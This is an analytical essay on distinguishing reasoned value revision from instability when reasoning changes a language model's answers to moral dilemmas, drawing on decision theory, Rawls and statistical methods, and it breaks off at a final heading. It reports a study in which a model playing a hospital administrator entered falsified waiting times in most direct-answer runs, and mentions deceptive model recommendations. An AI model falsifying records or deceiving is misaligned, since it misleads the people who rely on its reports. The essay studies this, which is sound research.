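# Telling reasoned value revision from instability when reasoning changes a language model's choice

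## When a model answers differently after reasoning

A language model is a program that generates text, and many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer a question. In arithmetic or programming, the reasoning mostly helps the model get the answer right. A moral dilemma may have no single right answer, yet the same model sometimes picks one course of action when it answers at once and another after it has reasoned. Such a shift may reflect a change in the model's values, where a "value" is the standing weight its choices give to a consideration such as honesty or safety, with no claim about consciousness. But chance, the wording of the question, a trained habit of refusing, or a better grasp of the facts can also change the answer while the model's values stay the same.

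### The basic experiment

A researcher gives a model the same two-option dilemma many times with reasoning off and many times with reasoning on, then compares how often the model chose each option. The model's weights are the same in both conditions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models this way on 100 scenarios, taking three answers per scenario in each condition. The majority answer changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model.

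In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested models on dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models chose the honest option more often after reasoning than before it.

In an invented case, a model works as an assistant in a plant's maintenance office, and a colleague tells it in confidence that he signed off a safety inspection that never took place. The model can keep the confidence or report the falsified record. It keeps the confidence in 60% of runs when it answers directly and in 25% when it reasons first. Each percentage comes from a choice distribution, which is the share of repeated runs in which the model picks each option under one fixed condition. The case counts as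 a flip because the most common answer changes from keeping the confidence to reporting. The researcher has done enough runs that repeating the experiment would not noticeably change either figure.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the situation is realistic. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the role of a hospital administrator whose job depends on a bonus for short waiting times. When told to answer with only the letter of an option, the model chose to enter a falsified waiting time in 20 of 32 runs. When asked in the third person what the administrator should do, and allowed to reason first, it settled on the honest entry. This comparison changes the point of view as well as the reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In another test, the model reasoned about the stakes while still acting as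 the administrator, and it chose violations less often than after a non-moral writing task of the same length.

### Why one question gets several answers

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software that runs the model then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this step as a weighted draw controlled by a setting called temperature. If the answer is a single letter, A for keeping the confidence and B for reporting, one draw determines the answer.

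Temperature changes how strongly a model favors the more likely token when sampling. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the model gives A 60% and B 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 1, it samples with those odds. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, and the model chooses A in about 69% of runs. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 100%. A researcher who tests only at temperature 0 would therefore see the model choose A every time and couldn't tell that B had a 40% chance at temperature 1.

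The random draws come from a number generator that starts from a value called the seed. In principle the same seed gives the same draws, but the computing system adds variation of its own, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates from the randomness that designers put in on purpose. Willison (2025), quoting the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this variation mainly to server load. The provider processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic, which very slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes both of the invented model's percentages.

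*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures instability in a related choice, whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request. A single run agreed with the verdict from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

A direct answer depends on one random draw, but an answer with reasoning follows hundreds or thousands of draws, and an early word can change the rest of the text. Yuan and colleagues measured one model's option probabilities after it had reasoned and found that it put more than 0.9 on the option it recommended. When the model reasoned afresh about the same dilemma, it could still recommend the other option, especially if its original recommendation had been deceptive. So the 25% in the invented case probably means that about one round of reasoning in four ends in a firm decision to keep the secret, not that the model finishes each round with a 75% probability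 of reporting.

### Reasoning settings and reasoning traces

Researchers cannot always turn a model's reasoning off. Some providers offer a switch, while others offer a cap on reasoning tokens or a scale of effort levels, and the strongest models increasingly have no off setting. OpenAI's developer guide says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept a request for no reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, also a developer guide, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that always reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, part of the manual for its testing software, covers several providers and adds Google's Gemini Pro models and recent versions of xAI's Grok. Other models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, still allow reasoning to be turned off. For a model that always reasons, "direct answering" has to mean the lowest available setting, so the experiment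 compares a little reasoning with more of it. Madur already had to do this for Gemini 3 Flash.

Switching reasoning on does not guarantee much reasoning. UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts they treat as easy, even at higher effort. In Madur's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per answer, perhaps two sentences, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. A null result would therefore mean something quite different for each model, so every reported flip rate should be accompanied by the token count.

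Researchers are also losing access to temperature settings and token probabilities. Anthropic's newer models allow only the default temperature. GPT-6 Astra has the same restriction and doesn't return token probabilities, so researchers have to estimate its choice distribution by asking the same question repeatedly.

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while reasoning, to the extent that the provider shows it. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the actual text, while closed models tend to return generated summaries. Anthropic has a different model write the summary. In the invented case, a researcher might therefore have only the two percentages, 60% and 25%, and a one-paragraph paraphrase of the reasoning.

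### Four routes from 60% to 25%

A small formula shows how little the two percentages settle by themselves. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which turn a percentage into a number that can run from very negative to very positive. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has about 0.4 and 25% has about −1.1. Let the invented model follow this rule:

log-odds of keeping the confidence = D/t + b

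D = (weight of confidence × 2) − (weight of safety × perceived danger)

D is the balance of considerations. The 2 stands for how much this particular confidence matters, and the perceived danger is how much harm the model thinks the falsified record could do. The two weights are the model's values. The noise t sets how loosely the choice follows the balance. When t is large, even a lopsided balance has little effect on the answer. The term b is a habit of leaning toward one kind of answer whatever the considerations are. The rule is a simplification made for this example, and a real model need not compute anything like it. It does share one feature with what Yuan and colleagues measured: the probability of the honest answer tended to fall as honesty required giving up more.

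In an example with direct answering, both weights are 1, the perceived danger is 3, t is 2 and b is 0.9. Then D is 2 − 3 = −1, the log-odds of keeping the confidence are −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and the model keeps it in 60% of runs. Because D is negative, the model's values favour reporting even before it reasons. It keeps the confidence in most runs only because of the habit, and with b at 0 it would do so in only 38%.

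Now let reasoning change exactly one quantity.

| What reasoning changes | Weight of safety | Perceived danger | Noise t | Habit b | Log-odds | Keeps the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct answering) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Weight of safety | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Perceived danger | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Noise | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |
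| Habit of response | 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 25% |

*The weight of safety doubles.* The model's estimate of the danger stays the same, so this is a change of value. Whether it is also value revision depends on whether reasons caused it, and explaining what that means requires a philosophical account of values.

*The perceived danger doubles.* While reasoning, the model works out that the skipped inspection concerned a pressure valve beside a busy workshop, a detail it overlooked when it answered at once. D falls to −4, as it does when the weight doubles. The preference for reporting is a derived preference, one that follows from a value together with beliefs about the case. Reasoning changed the beliefs but not the value, so the shift is a comprehension effect.

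*The noise falls.* Reasoning makes the model's choice follow the balance more closely. The balance is still −1, but it now counts for four times as much, enough to outweigh the habit. Lowering the sampling temperature of a direct answer could not do this, because it scales up the whole log-odds, including the habit, and would push the 60% higher.

Training can also shift a model's choice shares with no evident change in what the model favours. Reblitz-Richardson found that the last training stage of OLMo-3 slightly widened the gap between the model's judgments and its actions when measured in probabilities. No clear increase remained after correcting for the overall scale of the model's outputs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the change as consistent with sharpening, in which the model holds the same leanings more strongly. This is closer to a lower temperature than to a lower t.

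Keeping quiet is also a way of doing nothing, and some models lean toward doing nothing whatever the choice is. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures this with pairs of scenarios. In one version, a friend is waiting to hear whether to put down a badly injured deer, and the model must say whether he should. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so a view about what should happen to the deer can't explain both answers. The eight models tested gave this double "no" in 6% to 55% of scenarios, depending on the model. Those figures overstate the habit for ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which philosophical viewpoints clash. The average rate was about 30% in those scenarios and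 12% in a sample of the ones they left out.

In the same study, when prompts encouraged a model to consider moral principles before it committed to yes or no, the double "no" became rarer, though in some cases the double "yes" became more common. So reflection can plausibly shift a habit like b, even past zero. The shift is a mode effect if it appears across dilemmas whenever reasoning is on and nobody can trace it to a reason in the case.

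A safety weight of 1.5 combined with a habit of 0.15 also gives −1.1, as do infinitely many other combinations. More runs would not show which combination is right, because they would only measure the −1.1 more precisely, and one number cannot determine four unknowns.

Multiplying both weights in the formula by 4 has the same effect in every dilemma as dividing t by 4, so no record of choices could distinguish a model that cares four times as much about everything from one that chooses with a quarter of the noise. Choices can reveal only the weight of safety relative to the weight of confidence, and a claim that reasoning changed a model's values should be read as a claim about that ratio.

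### What depends on the explanation

The four explanations agree on the original dilemma and part ways on the next one. Suppose the same colleague confides that he backdated the inspection of a noticeboard, and the prompt says plainly that hardly anything could go wrong, so that the model takes the danger to be 1 whether or not it reasons. Under direct answering the formula has it keep this confidence in 80% of runs. With reasoning, the prediction depends on what reasoning did:

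- 71% if it doubled the weight of safety
- 80%, the same as without reasoning, if it had only brought out a danger that the first prompt left implicit
- 95% if it cut the noise, since the balance now favours discretion and the model follows the balance more closely
- 48% if it reversed the habit, which has the model reporting a trivial lapse about half the time

A developer would want to respond differently in each case. If reasoning makes the model give safety more weight, the model acts on different values with reasoning on and off, and the developer has to decide which values were intended and train toward them. If reasoning improves the model's comprehension, stating the danger in the prompt should move the direct answers to 25% as well. If reasoning reduces noise, the values need no correction, and the developer should keep reasoning on for decisions of this kind. A reversed habit is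 the most awkward to discover late, because in the original dilemma it looks like a new concern for safety. A developer who welcomed it as one would have released a model that informs on people over noticeboards.

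## What it would mean for a model to revise a value

In the formula for the invented model, a value could change only through a higher weight for safety. In real deliberation, five things can change while the model thinks about its colleague's falsified record, and some of them are easy to mistake for a new value.

*A belief about the case.* The model notices the pressure valve, and its estimate of the danger doubles.

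*A derived preference.* The model at first prefers to keep quiet because it expects the next scheduled inspection to catch any fault within a week. It then works out from the dates that the next inspection is eleven months away, and it prefers to report. It gives the workers and the colleague the same weight as before, and only its view of where each option leads has changed. (A belief can also change without moving any preference, as when the model notices that the colleague signed two forms and not one.)

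Reasoning can change how the model applies a vague value without changing how much weight it gives that value. The model gives honesty some weight, but "be honest" does not settle whether silence about someone else's false record is dishonest. It concludes that the silence is dishonest because the model helps maintain these records and other people rely on them. Honesty now applies to a case where it had seemed irrelevant.

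The model can change *the weight between two values*. Its beliefs and its understanding of honesty stay the same, but it gives safety twice as much weight relative to confidence as before.

A model can revise its values by adding a new one. Suppose it concludes that the people in the workshop never agreed to run this risk. None of its earlier choices gave any weight to consent separately from harm. From then on in its reasoning, it would object to exposing people to even a tiny risk without asking them.

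On a narrow reading, a model revises a value only when the weight of one consideration changes relative to others. This includes doubling the weight of safety and giving weight to consent, which had none before. A wide reading also includes the conclusion that silence is dishonest. Neither reading includes the new belief or the derived preference.

One argument for the wide reading is that people often change morally when they realize that an old value applies to something they had never applied it to. But "this silence deceives people" could also be classed as a belief about the case. The narrow reading avoids that dispute, and it fits the fact that we can infer only relative weights from choices.

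On either reading, reasons must cause the change. If swapping the order of the two options changed the weight given to safety, that would be instability, however large the change. The reasons need not be good, and a model whose reasoning leads it to give safety less weight has still revised a value. The model also doesn't have to endorse the new weight. Endorsement is closer to what the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson required of a person's desires.

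### New reasons with the same weights

Standard decision theory allows changes in belief and in derived preference, but not the other changes. As *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes it, a rational agent's fundamental preferences, those over fully specified outcomes, stay fixed. Only its preferences between uncertain prospects can change, and only because it has learned something about the likely outcomes.

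In Dietrich and List's account, an agent has a set of motivating reasons and a weighing relation. Motivating reasons are propositions that can affect the agent's preference for the options they are true of. The weighing relation ranks combinations of reasons. The agent prefers one option to another when the weighing relation ranks the motivating reasons true of the first above those true of the second.

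Two axioms connect the agent's motivating reasons to its preferences. If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them. If new reasons start to motivate the agent but none of them is true of either option, its preference between those options does not change. Given a mild condition on which sets of reasons can motivate the agent, Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates its preferences in every motivational state.

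In the simplest version, each reason R has a numerical weight w(R), and the weights add up:

x is preferred to y if and only if Σ w(R) over motivating reasons true of x > Σ w(R) over motivating reasons true of y

In one of their examples, about health care, "available to everyone" has weight 2 and "cheap for me" has weight 1. Someone motivated only by cost prefers a cheap system that leaves people out to an expensive one that covers everyone. Once universal access motivates her too, the cheap system scores 1 and the expensive one scores 2, so her preference reverses although neither weight has changed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in applied decision analysis that also represents options by their properties.

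The invented model can also go from 60% to 25% by reversing its preference in this way. Let both weights be 1, the perceived danger 3, the noise t = 2 and the habit b = −0.6, whether or not the model reasons. Even before reasoning, the model would rate the danger at 3 if asked, but the danger plays no part in the choice when it answers directly. D is then 2, the log-odds are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the model keeps the confidence in 60% of runs. When it reasons, the danger enters the sum, so D is −1, the log-odds are −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, and the share falls to 25%.

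Dietrich and List leave open what makes a reason motivating. The agent may only need to be able to draw the relevant distinction, or it may need to understand vividly what is at stake, or it may need to pay attention to the reason. Attention is the easiest of these to connect with a reasoning trace, because once the model has written that someone could get hurt, those words are part of the text it uses to generate every later token.

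Dietrich and List call this kind of change reason-based deliberation, and they hold that it can alter even fundamental preferences. But the weighing relation stays the same throughout, and they call it an open question whether deliberation can change that too. So their theory doesn't directly support value revision on the narrow reading, even for people. It also makes the new concern for consent ambiguous. Consent may have had no weight before, or it may have had a weight that never affected the model's choices because the model had never attended to consent.

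A defender of the standard theory may have trouble redescribing all of this as learning. Dietrich and List (2009) argue in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* that some preference changes come from experiences or psychological changes that are distinct from learning information. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives more detailed reasons. A learner in the standard sense must have assigned some probability in advance to every possibility it later takes into account, so it can never have been simply unaware of one. Learning also tends to go in one direction, so it doesn't easily explain an agent that switches back and forth between two preferences as the context changes.

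That last argument is weaker for language models than for people. A model that starts each run afresh can work out the same fact whenever reasoning is on and lack it whenever reasoning is off. Its answers would then switch between 60% and 25% through learning alone.

Dietrich and List's treatment of disagreement suggests a way to narrow down why a model's choices differ. If two people still disagree after sharing all the relevant information, either different reasons motivate them or they weigh the same reasons differently. A researcher can treat the two reasoning settings as the two people. She first states the danger in the prompt, so that the beliefs match, and then names both considerations, so that both can motivate the choice. Any remaining difference comes from how the considerations are weighed, or from noise and habit, which a theory of rational agents leaves out. The procedure can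 still mislead, because a model may treat the mention of a consideration as a hint about the answer the researcher wants.

### Which answers count as considered

The comparison so far has treated direct and reasoned answers as equally good evidence of what a model values. John Rawls faced a similar problem with people and did not trust all moral judgments equally. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), he sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. He calls the rest considered judgments, which people make under conditions that favour getting the answer right.

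When Reblitz-Richardson's model chose to falsify the waiting time, it was answering as an administrator whose job was at stake. Rawls would discard a person's judgment in that position. He would give more weight to what the model concluded in the third person, where the one judging had nothing at stake.

Rawls's earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), gives a stricter list of seven conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the judgment and have nothing to gain by it. The judgment must concern an actual conflict of interests, follow a careful inquiry into the facts, and feel certain to the judge. It must be stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at different times. It must also be intuitive, which for Rawls means that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

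These conditions do not all favour the answer with reasoning. The requirement to inquire into the facts favours it, since a one-letter answer leaves little room for inquiry. If each run counts as one judge, the stability requirement rules out a 60–40 split and probably a 75–25 split. The requirement that judgments be intuitive may count against the reasoned answer, because Rawls wanted to test principles against judgments, and a judgment derived from a principle can't test that principle. Similarly, if a developer has trained a model to recite that safety outranks confidentiality, and the model's reasoning applies that rule, the answer is weak evidence that the rule describes the model's choices in general.

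Taken literally, the 1951 list would also exclude almost every dilemma in this field, because it rules out hypothetical cases. The shorter description in *A Theory of Justice* omits that condition.

In Rawls's account, a person reaches reflective equilibrium after she has considered various accounts of justice and either revised her judgments to fit one of them or kept her original convictions. Rawls distinguishes a modest version, in which reflection only smooths out irregularities in her existing sense of justice, from an ambitious one, in which she considers every plausible account and the arguments for it, and her sense of justice may shift radically. In the invented model, the modest version resembles a drop in the noise and the ambitious one resembles a change in the weights.

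He adds that people are especially likely to give up a judgment when they find an explanation for it that undermines their confidence in it. The invented model might reason that it had favored silence mainly because silence required no action. It would then have a reason to discount its direct answer without giving safety any more weight than before.

### The objection from fixed parameters

A sceptic can object that none of this applies to a language model, because nothing in the model changes while it reasons. ("Parameters" here means the numbers that training sets inside the model, to keep them apart from the weights of safety and confidence.)

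1. If a model has values, its parameters determine them.
2. Reasoning does not change the parameters.
3. The next run starts from the same parameters, without the text of the previous run.
4. So reasoning revises no value.

The second and third premises are true of the basic experiment. A developer could make them false by saving the model's conclusion in a memory that later runs read, or by training the model on its own reasoning, but then the two conditions would no longer involve the same model starting from the same point. The objection also reflects the ordinary expectation that a revision will last. We would hardly say that someone had revised her values if she changed them on Monday and had her old ones back on Tuesday, with no memory of the change.

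#### Reasoning uncovers a standing value

One reply accepts the conclusion and gives a different account of the flip. In the 1990s the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, on which people have consistent preferences that their first choices in an unfamiliar setting reflect badly. With practice and feedback, their choices come to match those preferences. For a model, the argument would go like this:

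1. Training gives the model a standing weight for safety relative to confidence.
2. Noise, habit and oversight distort its direct answers.
3. Reasoning removes some of the distortion.
4. So the answers with reasoning reflect the standing weight more accurately.

This fits the version of the invented model in which reasoning only reduces the noise. If reasoning also removed the habit, the model would keep the confidence in just 12% of runs. Rawls's comparison between a sense of justice and a native speaker's sense of grammar helps here, because a speaker who makes fewer slips when she slows down has not learned a new grammar.

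On this view, the shift from 60% to 25% should be called "discovery" rather than "revision." "Instability" describes the direct answers, which vary even though the underlying value is steady.

The reply is weakest in its claim that reasoning removes distortion. Plott's hypothesis relies on feedback, and a model reasoning about an imaginary colleague gets none. Reasoning may also add distortion, such as a mode effect that favours reporting in every dilemma. Defending the reply requires independent evidence that the reasoned answers are more accurate, for example that different lines of reasoning converge. Yuan and colleagues found that fresh reasoning about the same dilemma could end in the opposite recommendation, which is evidence against convergence at least in those cases.

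#### Reasoning builds a preference

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ready-made preference to discover and construct one when somebody asks. In experiments that he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Choosing and pricing seemed to produce different preferences. The corresponding argument for models denies that the parameters alone determine the value:

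1. Before the model reasons, its parameters settle no definite weight for safety against this confidence. They only make it more or less likely to bring up various considerations.
2. While reasoning, the model writes down some of these considerations and treats some as more important than others.
3. The final choice depends on that text as well as on the parameters.
4. So the preference comes into existence during the run.

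"Revision" can then describe a change within a run, such as when the model favours the colleague at the start of a trace and the workers at the end. It can't describe the difference between direct and reasoned answers, because those are separate constructions and neither is an earlier version of the other. "Instability" also loses some of its meaning, because a change of wording can't disturb a settled preference if there was never one. A researcher can only say how much the constructions differ.

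The best objection is that a model may construct its preferences very regularly. Suppose thousands of reasoned runs keep giving 25%, and the model keeps the noticeboard confidence in 71% of runs, as a doubled weight for safety predicts. Something lasting must then govern how the model constructs its preferences. That regularity is already a standing weight, and so a value, even if the model forms each preference on the spot.

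#### A value is a disposition to choose after reflection

A sugar cube is soluble while it is dry, because it would dissolve in water. A value might likewise be a matter of what the model would choose if it reflected:

1. To hold a value is to be disposed to choose in line with it after adequate reflection.
2. The parameters fix this disposition, whether or not the model reflects on a given occasion.
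3. Answers with reasoning are evidence of the disposition, while direct answers show only what the model does without reflecting.
4. So the model can have the same value throughout, and its direct answers can depart from it.

Dietrich and List's theory allows something similar. The least demanding interpretation of their weighing relation treats it as a set of dispositions to prefer some combinations of properties to others, and the agent need not have conscious access to it. On this account, a model's preferences can change while its parameters stay fixed, because the parameters determine which preference it would have in each state, and reasoning changes the state.

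"Revision" would then mean a change in the disposition, which would require more training or a lasting addition to what the model reads. "Instability" would mean only variation among the answers the model gives after reasoning. The 60–40 split among the direct answers would not be evidence that the model's values are unstable, but the 75–25 split with reasoning might be.

"Adequate reflection" is the difficult part of the definition. Rawls suggests that the judgments a person reaches may depend on where she starts or how she reflects, but he sets the question aside as beyond reach. Researchers can test this in models. Suppose the invented model keeps the confidence in 25% of runs after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, in 45% after 10,000, and in 40% if the prompt asks it to begin with the colleague's interests. It would then have a different disposition for each way of reflecting, and the definition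 would not determine which one is its value. Someone could choose a standard procedure for reflection, but would have to defend that choice.

None of the replies shows that reasoning in one run changes the model's values in the next. A researcher can still claim value revision by comparing the model's choices with and without reasoning. This means estimating the value weights that best fit its direct choices over many dilemmas, doing the same for its reasoned choices, and checking whether reasons produced the difference. The objection still matters in practice because the model has to make the change again in every run. A developer who wants the revised weights has to leave reasoning on or train the model to apply them without it.

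### Changing priorities and changing preferences

An earlier line of AI research used "instability" in almost the opposite sense. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that behaves as its developers intend would still do so after examining its own goals. They pictured an agent's plans as a stack, with its highest-level goals at the top and its immediate tasks at the bottom. A capable agent has to step back from a task that isn't working. They proposed that it should do so when replanning from some higher level, with everything it now knows, would change its immediate priority.

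They defined preference instability as a separate risk. An agent has it if it would choose to modify its high-level preferences after examining them explicitly. Such an agent might give identical answers in a thousand runs, so the term does not refer to random variation. If the agent modified those preferences for reasons and gave some consideration a new weight, the change would be value revision in the sense used here.

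In the plant example, "leave the record alone" might be low in the stack, below "keep this confidence", with "be a trustworthy colleague" and "keep people safe" near the top. A model that drops the task of leaving the record alone has changed a priority, while deciding that trustworthiness doesn't matter would change something closer to a value.

Lucassen and colleagues tested the two risks separately on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. To study changes of priority, they had the models try to solve quadratic equations by factoring, using only equations for which factoring fails. They interrupted the work at intervals to ask whether to switch to the quadratic formula. GPT-4 became more inclined to switch shortly before it did so, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such rise. GPT-4 was more likely to choose the switch when it reasoned about the question than when it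 answered in one token, while GPT-3.5-turbo was less likely to. The goal was always to solve the equation, so only the method changed. Several wordings of the question passed the researchers' checks but gave considerably different results, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily.

To test for preference instability, Lucassen and colleagues asked language models to choose between every pair of six cards from the card game Dominion. They counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and then asked the model whether to remove each one. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it chose to remove every cycle it was asked about. They took these removals as a sign that more capable models might also abandon unstable preferences that matter for safety.

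Drawing conclusions about values from preferences between cards is a large step. A preference between two Dominion cards is a derived preference, which depends on the aim of winning and on beliefs about what the cards do. A model that removes a cycle from such preferences may be correcting a mistake about strategy. Lucassen and colleagues found the cycle counts hard to interpret and described their results as very preliminary.

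Later work has tested whether preferences are coherent in newer models and across a wider range of subjects. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements and wrote six variants of each, so that one desirable property increased over seven steps. They compared each step with 30 other statements, using 20 forced choices per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a statement less often as the desirable property increases. In the plant, such a model would report a skipped inspection at least as often when the inspection concerns something more dangerous.

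The smallest GPT-5.4 model, Nano, passed this test in 25.3% of comparisons with reasoning off and 58.2% with it on. Mini rose from 54.1% to 74.3%, and the standard model from 41.3% to 58.6%. The test is strict, because a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, but even Mini with reasoning on failed about a quarter of the comparisons. The standard model is larger than Mini but did worse, which is a reason not to generalize from Lucassen and colleagues' contrast between two old models.

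More orderly choices could mean that reasoning uncovered a standing value, reduced noise, or gave the model time to construct its preferences more carefully. Ajayi and colleagues also changed the prompt when they turned reasoning on, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. Greater order doesn't show whether the model changed how much weight it gives each value. A model could become perfectly consistent while giving safety the same weight as before, or twice as much.

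### Shifts that are neither, and shifts that are both

A shift in a model's choice is value revision only if the model changes how much weight it gives a consideration, and instability only if the cause of the shift gives no reason for either option. Many shifts are neither. If the invented model reports because it has noticed the pressure valve, it has a good reason and its values haven't changed. If it already knew about the danger and reasoning only led it to take the danger into account, it still has a reason for its answer, but on the narrow reading it hasn't revised a value.

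A researcher who treats value revision and instability as the only possibilities could therefore mistake a steady result for value revision. Suppose she repeats the reasoned runs a thousand times, rewords the prompt in ten ways, and gets 25% every time. This is good evidence against instability, but noticing the valve, attending to a known danger, or a mode effect could each produce the same result.

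Revision and instability can also occur together. Suppose that in half of the runs where the model reasons, it thinks of the fact that the workers never agreed to the risk. In those runs it gives weight to consent and keeps the confidence 25% of the time. In the other half it keeps the confidence 60% of the time, as it does when it answers directly, so the overall share is 42.5%. The thought comes up by chance, but it is a reason, and it changes how the model weighs the considerations in the runs where it appears. Someone who looked only at how much the answers vary would attribute all of the variation to instability. Sorting the runs by whether the trace mentions consent would show two separate groups.

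## Chance variation between repeated runs

The researcher in the invented case ran her dilemma enough times to estimate both percentages precisely. Madur collected only three answers per condition, and chance can easily change the majority of three. A flip is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor, which is the rate at which answers differ when only the random sampling changes. A researcher can measure it by running the direct condition twice and comparing the two batches in the same way as direct and reasoned answers.

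### How often chance produces a flip

Suppose reasoning has no effect, and the model keeps the colleague's confidence in 60% of runs in both conditions. The researcher takes three answers in each condition and goes by the majority. The majority keeps the confidence if all three answers do or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The two majorities can differ in two ways, so the probability that they differ is:

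2 × 0.648 × 0.352 ≈ 0.46

The experiment therefore shows a flip 46% of the time even though reasoning changed nothing. If the model keeps the secret in 95% of runs, the same calculation gives a flip rate of 1.4%. A benchmark of 100 dilemmas would produce about 46 false flips if they were all like the first, and one or two if they were all like the second. So a flip count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the dilemmas are close calls for that model.

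Taking the majority choice over more runs reduces chance disagreement, but slowly. If a model picks one of two options 60% of the time, the majorities from two sets of 11 runs still differ about 37% of the time, and those from two sets of 101 runs differ about 4% of the time.

A real shift can look much like chance variation. If reasoning lowers the rate at which the model keeps the confidence from 60% to 25%, the majority of three runs with reasoning will differ from the majority of three runs without it about 60% of the time. That is not much more than the 46% expected from chance alone. In about one experiment in 18, the majority changes in the opposite direction, from reporting to keeping the confidence.

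Comparing the shares themselves works better than comparing majorities. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of 35 points is more than five standard errors. With 20 runs per condition, the same gap is only 2.4 standard errors. Smaller shifts require more runs, and detecting a fall from 60% to 50% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes nearly 400 runs per condition.

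### The true-and-error model

Psychologists have the same problem with people, who often choose differently when they see the same two options again. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes a way to separate random errors from changes of preference. Birnbaum traces the idea to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, whose experiments with bets came up earlier.

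In the simplest error model, a person has a true preference between two options but picks the other one with probability e. The true preference may change between sessions but not within a session. The researcher asks each question at least twice per session, with other questions in between, and attributes any disagreement between the repeats to error. Two repeats disagree when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%, repeats disagree 18% of the time.

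The two reasoning conditions can take the place of two sessions. Suppose a model answers many dilemmas once directly and once with reasoning, with a 10% error rate in both conditions, and its answers disagree on 30% of the dilemmas. Let c be the share of dilemmas on which the true preference changed. Where it didn't change, the answers disagree 18% of the time. Where it did, they disagree unless exactly one of them is an error, so 82% of the time. Then:

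0.30 = 0.82c + 0.18(1 − c)

c = (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 0.19

About 19% of the dilemmas had a real change in answer. Subtracting 18 from 30 would give 12%, which is too low because an error can also hide a real change by making the two answers match.

The researcher needs repeated runs in both conditions, since reasoning may change the error rate. If the rate falls to 5% with reasoning, an unchanged dilemma gives different answers across the conditions only 14% of the time, and the estimate of c rises to 22%. Error rates can differ between dilemmas without biasing the estimate, unless the real changes cluster in the close calls, in which case the estimate is too low.

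Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a true change as one in how a person evaluates, weighs or combines information, and they count misreading the problem as an error. But the calculation detects an error only if it occurs in some repeats and not others. If the model overlooks the pressure valve every time it answers directly, its direct answers agree with each other, and a change of choice caused by noticing the valve while reasoning counts as a true change. The calculation removes only chance variation, so the 19% includes comprehension effects and mode effects along with any value revision.

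Different patterns of answers can also produce the same choice share. In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical cases, a person answers the same question twice in each of 20 sessions. She picks A both times in the first eight sessions and B both times in the last twelve. Her share for B is 60%, the same as we would expect if she chose B at random with that probability each time. But her two answers always agree within a session, whereas random choices would disagree in about 48% of sessions.

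A language model that starts each run afresh normally behaves like the random chooser. When the invented model answers directly twice, it keeps the confidence both times in 36% of cases, reports both times in 16% and gives different answers in 48%. The true-and-error model fits these figures exactly if the invented model always prefers keeping the confidence and errs 40% of the time. But a model that was close to indifferent would produce the same figures, so calling the 40% "error" is questionable. The true-and-error method is more useful across many dilemmas than for one.

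The true-and-error model predicts that switches from A to B will be as common as switches from B to A. A clear imbalance between two batches of the same condition would count against this prediction, and might mean that the provider had changed the system without changing the language model's name.

### Variation between traces and after one trace

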